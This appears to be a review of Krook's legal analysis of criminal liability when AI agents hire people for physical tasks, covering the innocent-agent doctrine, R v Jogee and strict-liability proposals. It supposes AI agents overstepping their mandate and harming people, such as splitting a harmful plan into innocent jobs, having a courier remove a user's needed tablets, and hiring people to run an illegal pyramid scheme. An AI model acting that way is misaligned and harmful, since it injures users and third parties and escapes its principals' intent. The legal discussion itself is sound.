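An AI agent can also get people to act for it. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical jobs. One advertisement was for someone to meet the agent's user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook notes that the site is opaque and that some users call it a scam, but it shows that the arrangement is possible.

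An AI agent could divide a harmful plan into jobs that each look harmless. Suppose Nora's agent hires a courier to collect the spare tablets from her kitchen and take them to a pharmacy for disposal. The courier contributes to her stroke without knowing that she still needs the tablets. Criminal law calls such a person an innocent agent. Krook illustrates this with an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, handed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

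Under the rule, responsibility passes up to whoever set the innocent person to work. This works well when a user plans a crime and has an agent hire the helpers, but it fails if nobody at the top of the chain intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make lots of money and later finds that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend this, the developer did not foresee it, and the agent can't have a guilty mind. Krook concludes that none of them is liable, and that the hired people are liable only if they knew what they were involved in.

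That conclusion is convincing for crimes that require intent, but someone may still be responsible. The developer may have been careless, since an agent that can spend money and hire strangers needs testing for this kind of plan. The user may also have been careless, for instance by handing over a credit card and not checking the account for weeks. The victims could therefore have a claim for compensation even if no one could be convicted.

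The law is less clear when a user intends a small crime and the agent commits a worse one. Krook says the test is whether the user foresaw the worse crime as possible. But the UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intent. A user who knew that an agent might commit the worse crime, but did not want it to, is therefore harder to convict in England than Krook suggests.

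Krook proposes to close the gap partly by making users and the people they hire strictly liable for commonly known risks. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks, and anyone who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit an offence. The last proposal is sensible, since someone who disables a safeguard takes over part of the developer's control. But strict liability would be harsh on the courier, who knows less than anyone else involved and may be earning ten pounds for the job. It would be fairer to punish hired workers who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking about it, and Krook thinks the law may already allow this.

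Developers and hiring sites could also tell workers when a job comes from an AI agent, who it is for and how to reach that person. The courier could then check with Nora before taking her tablets away.
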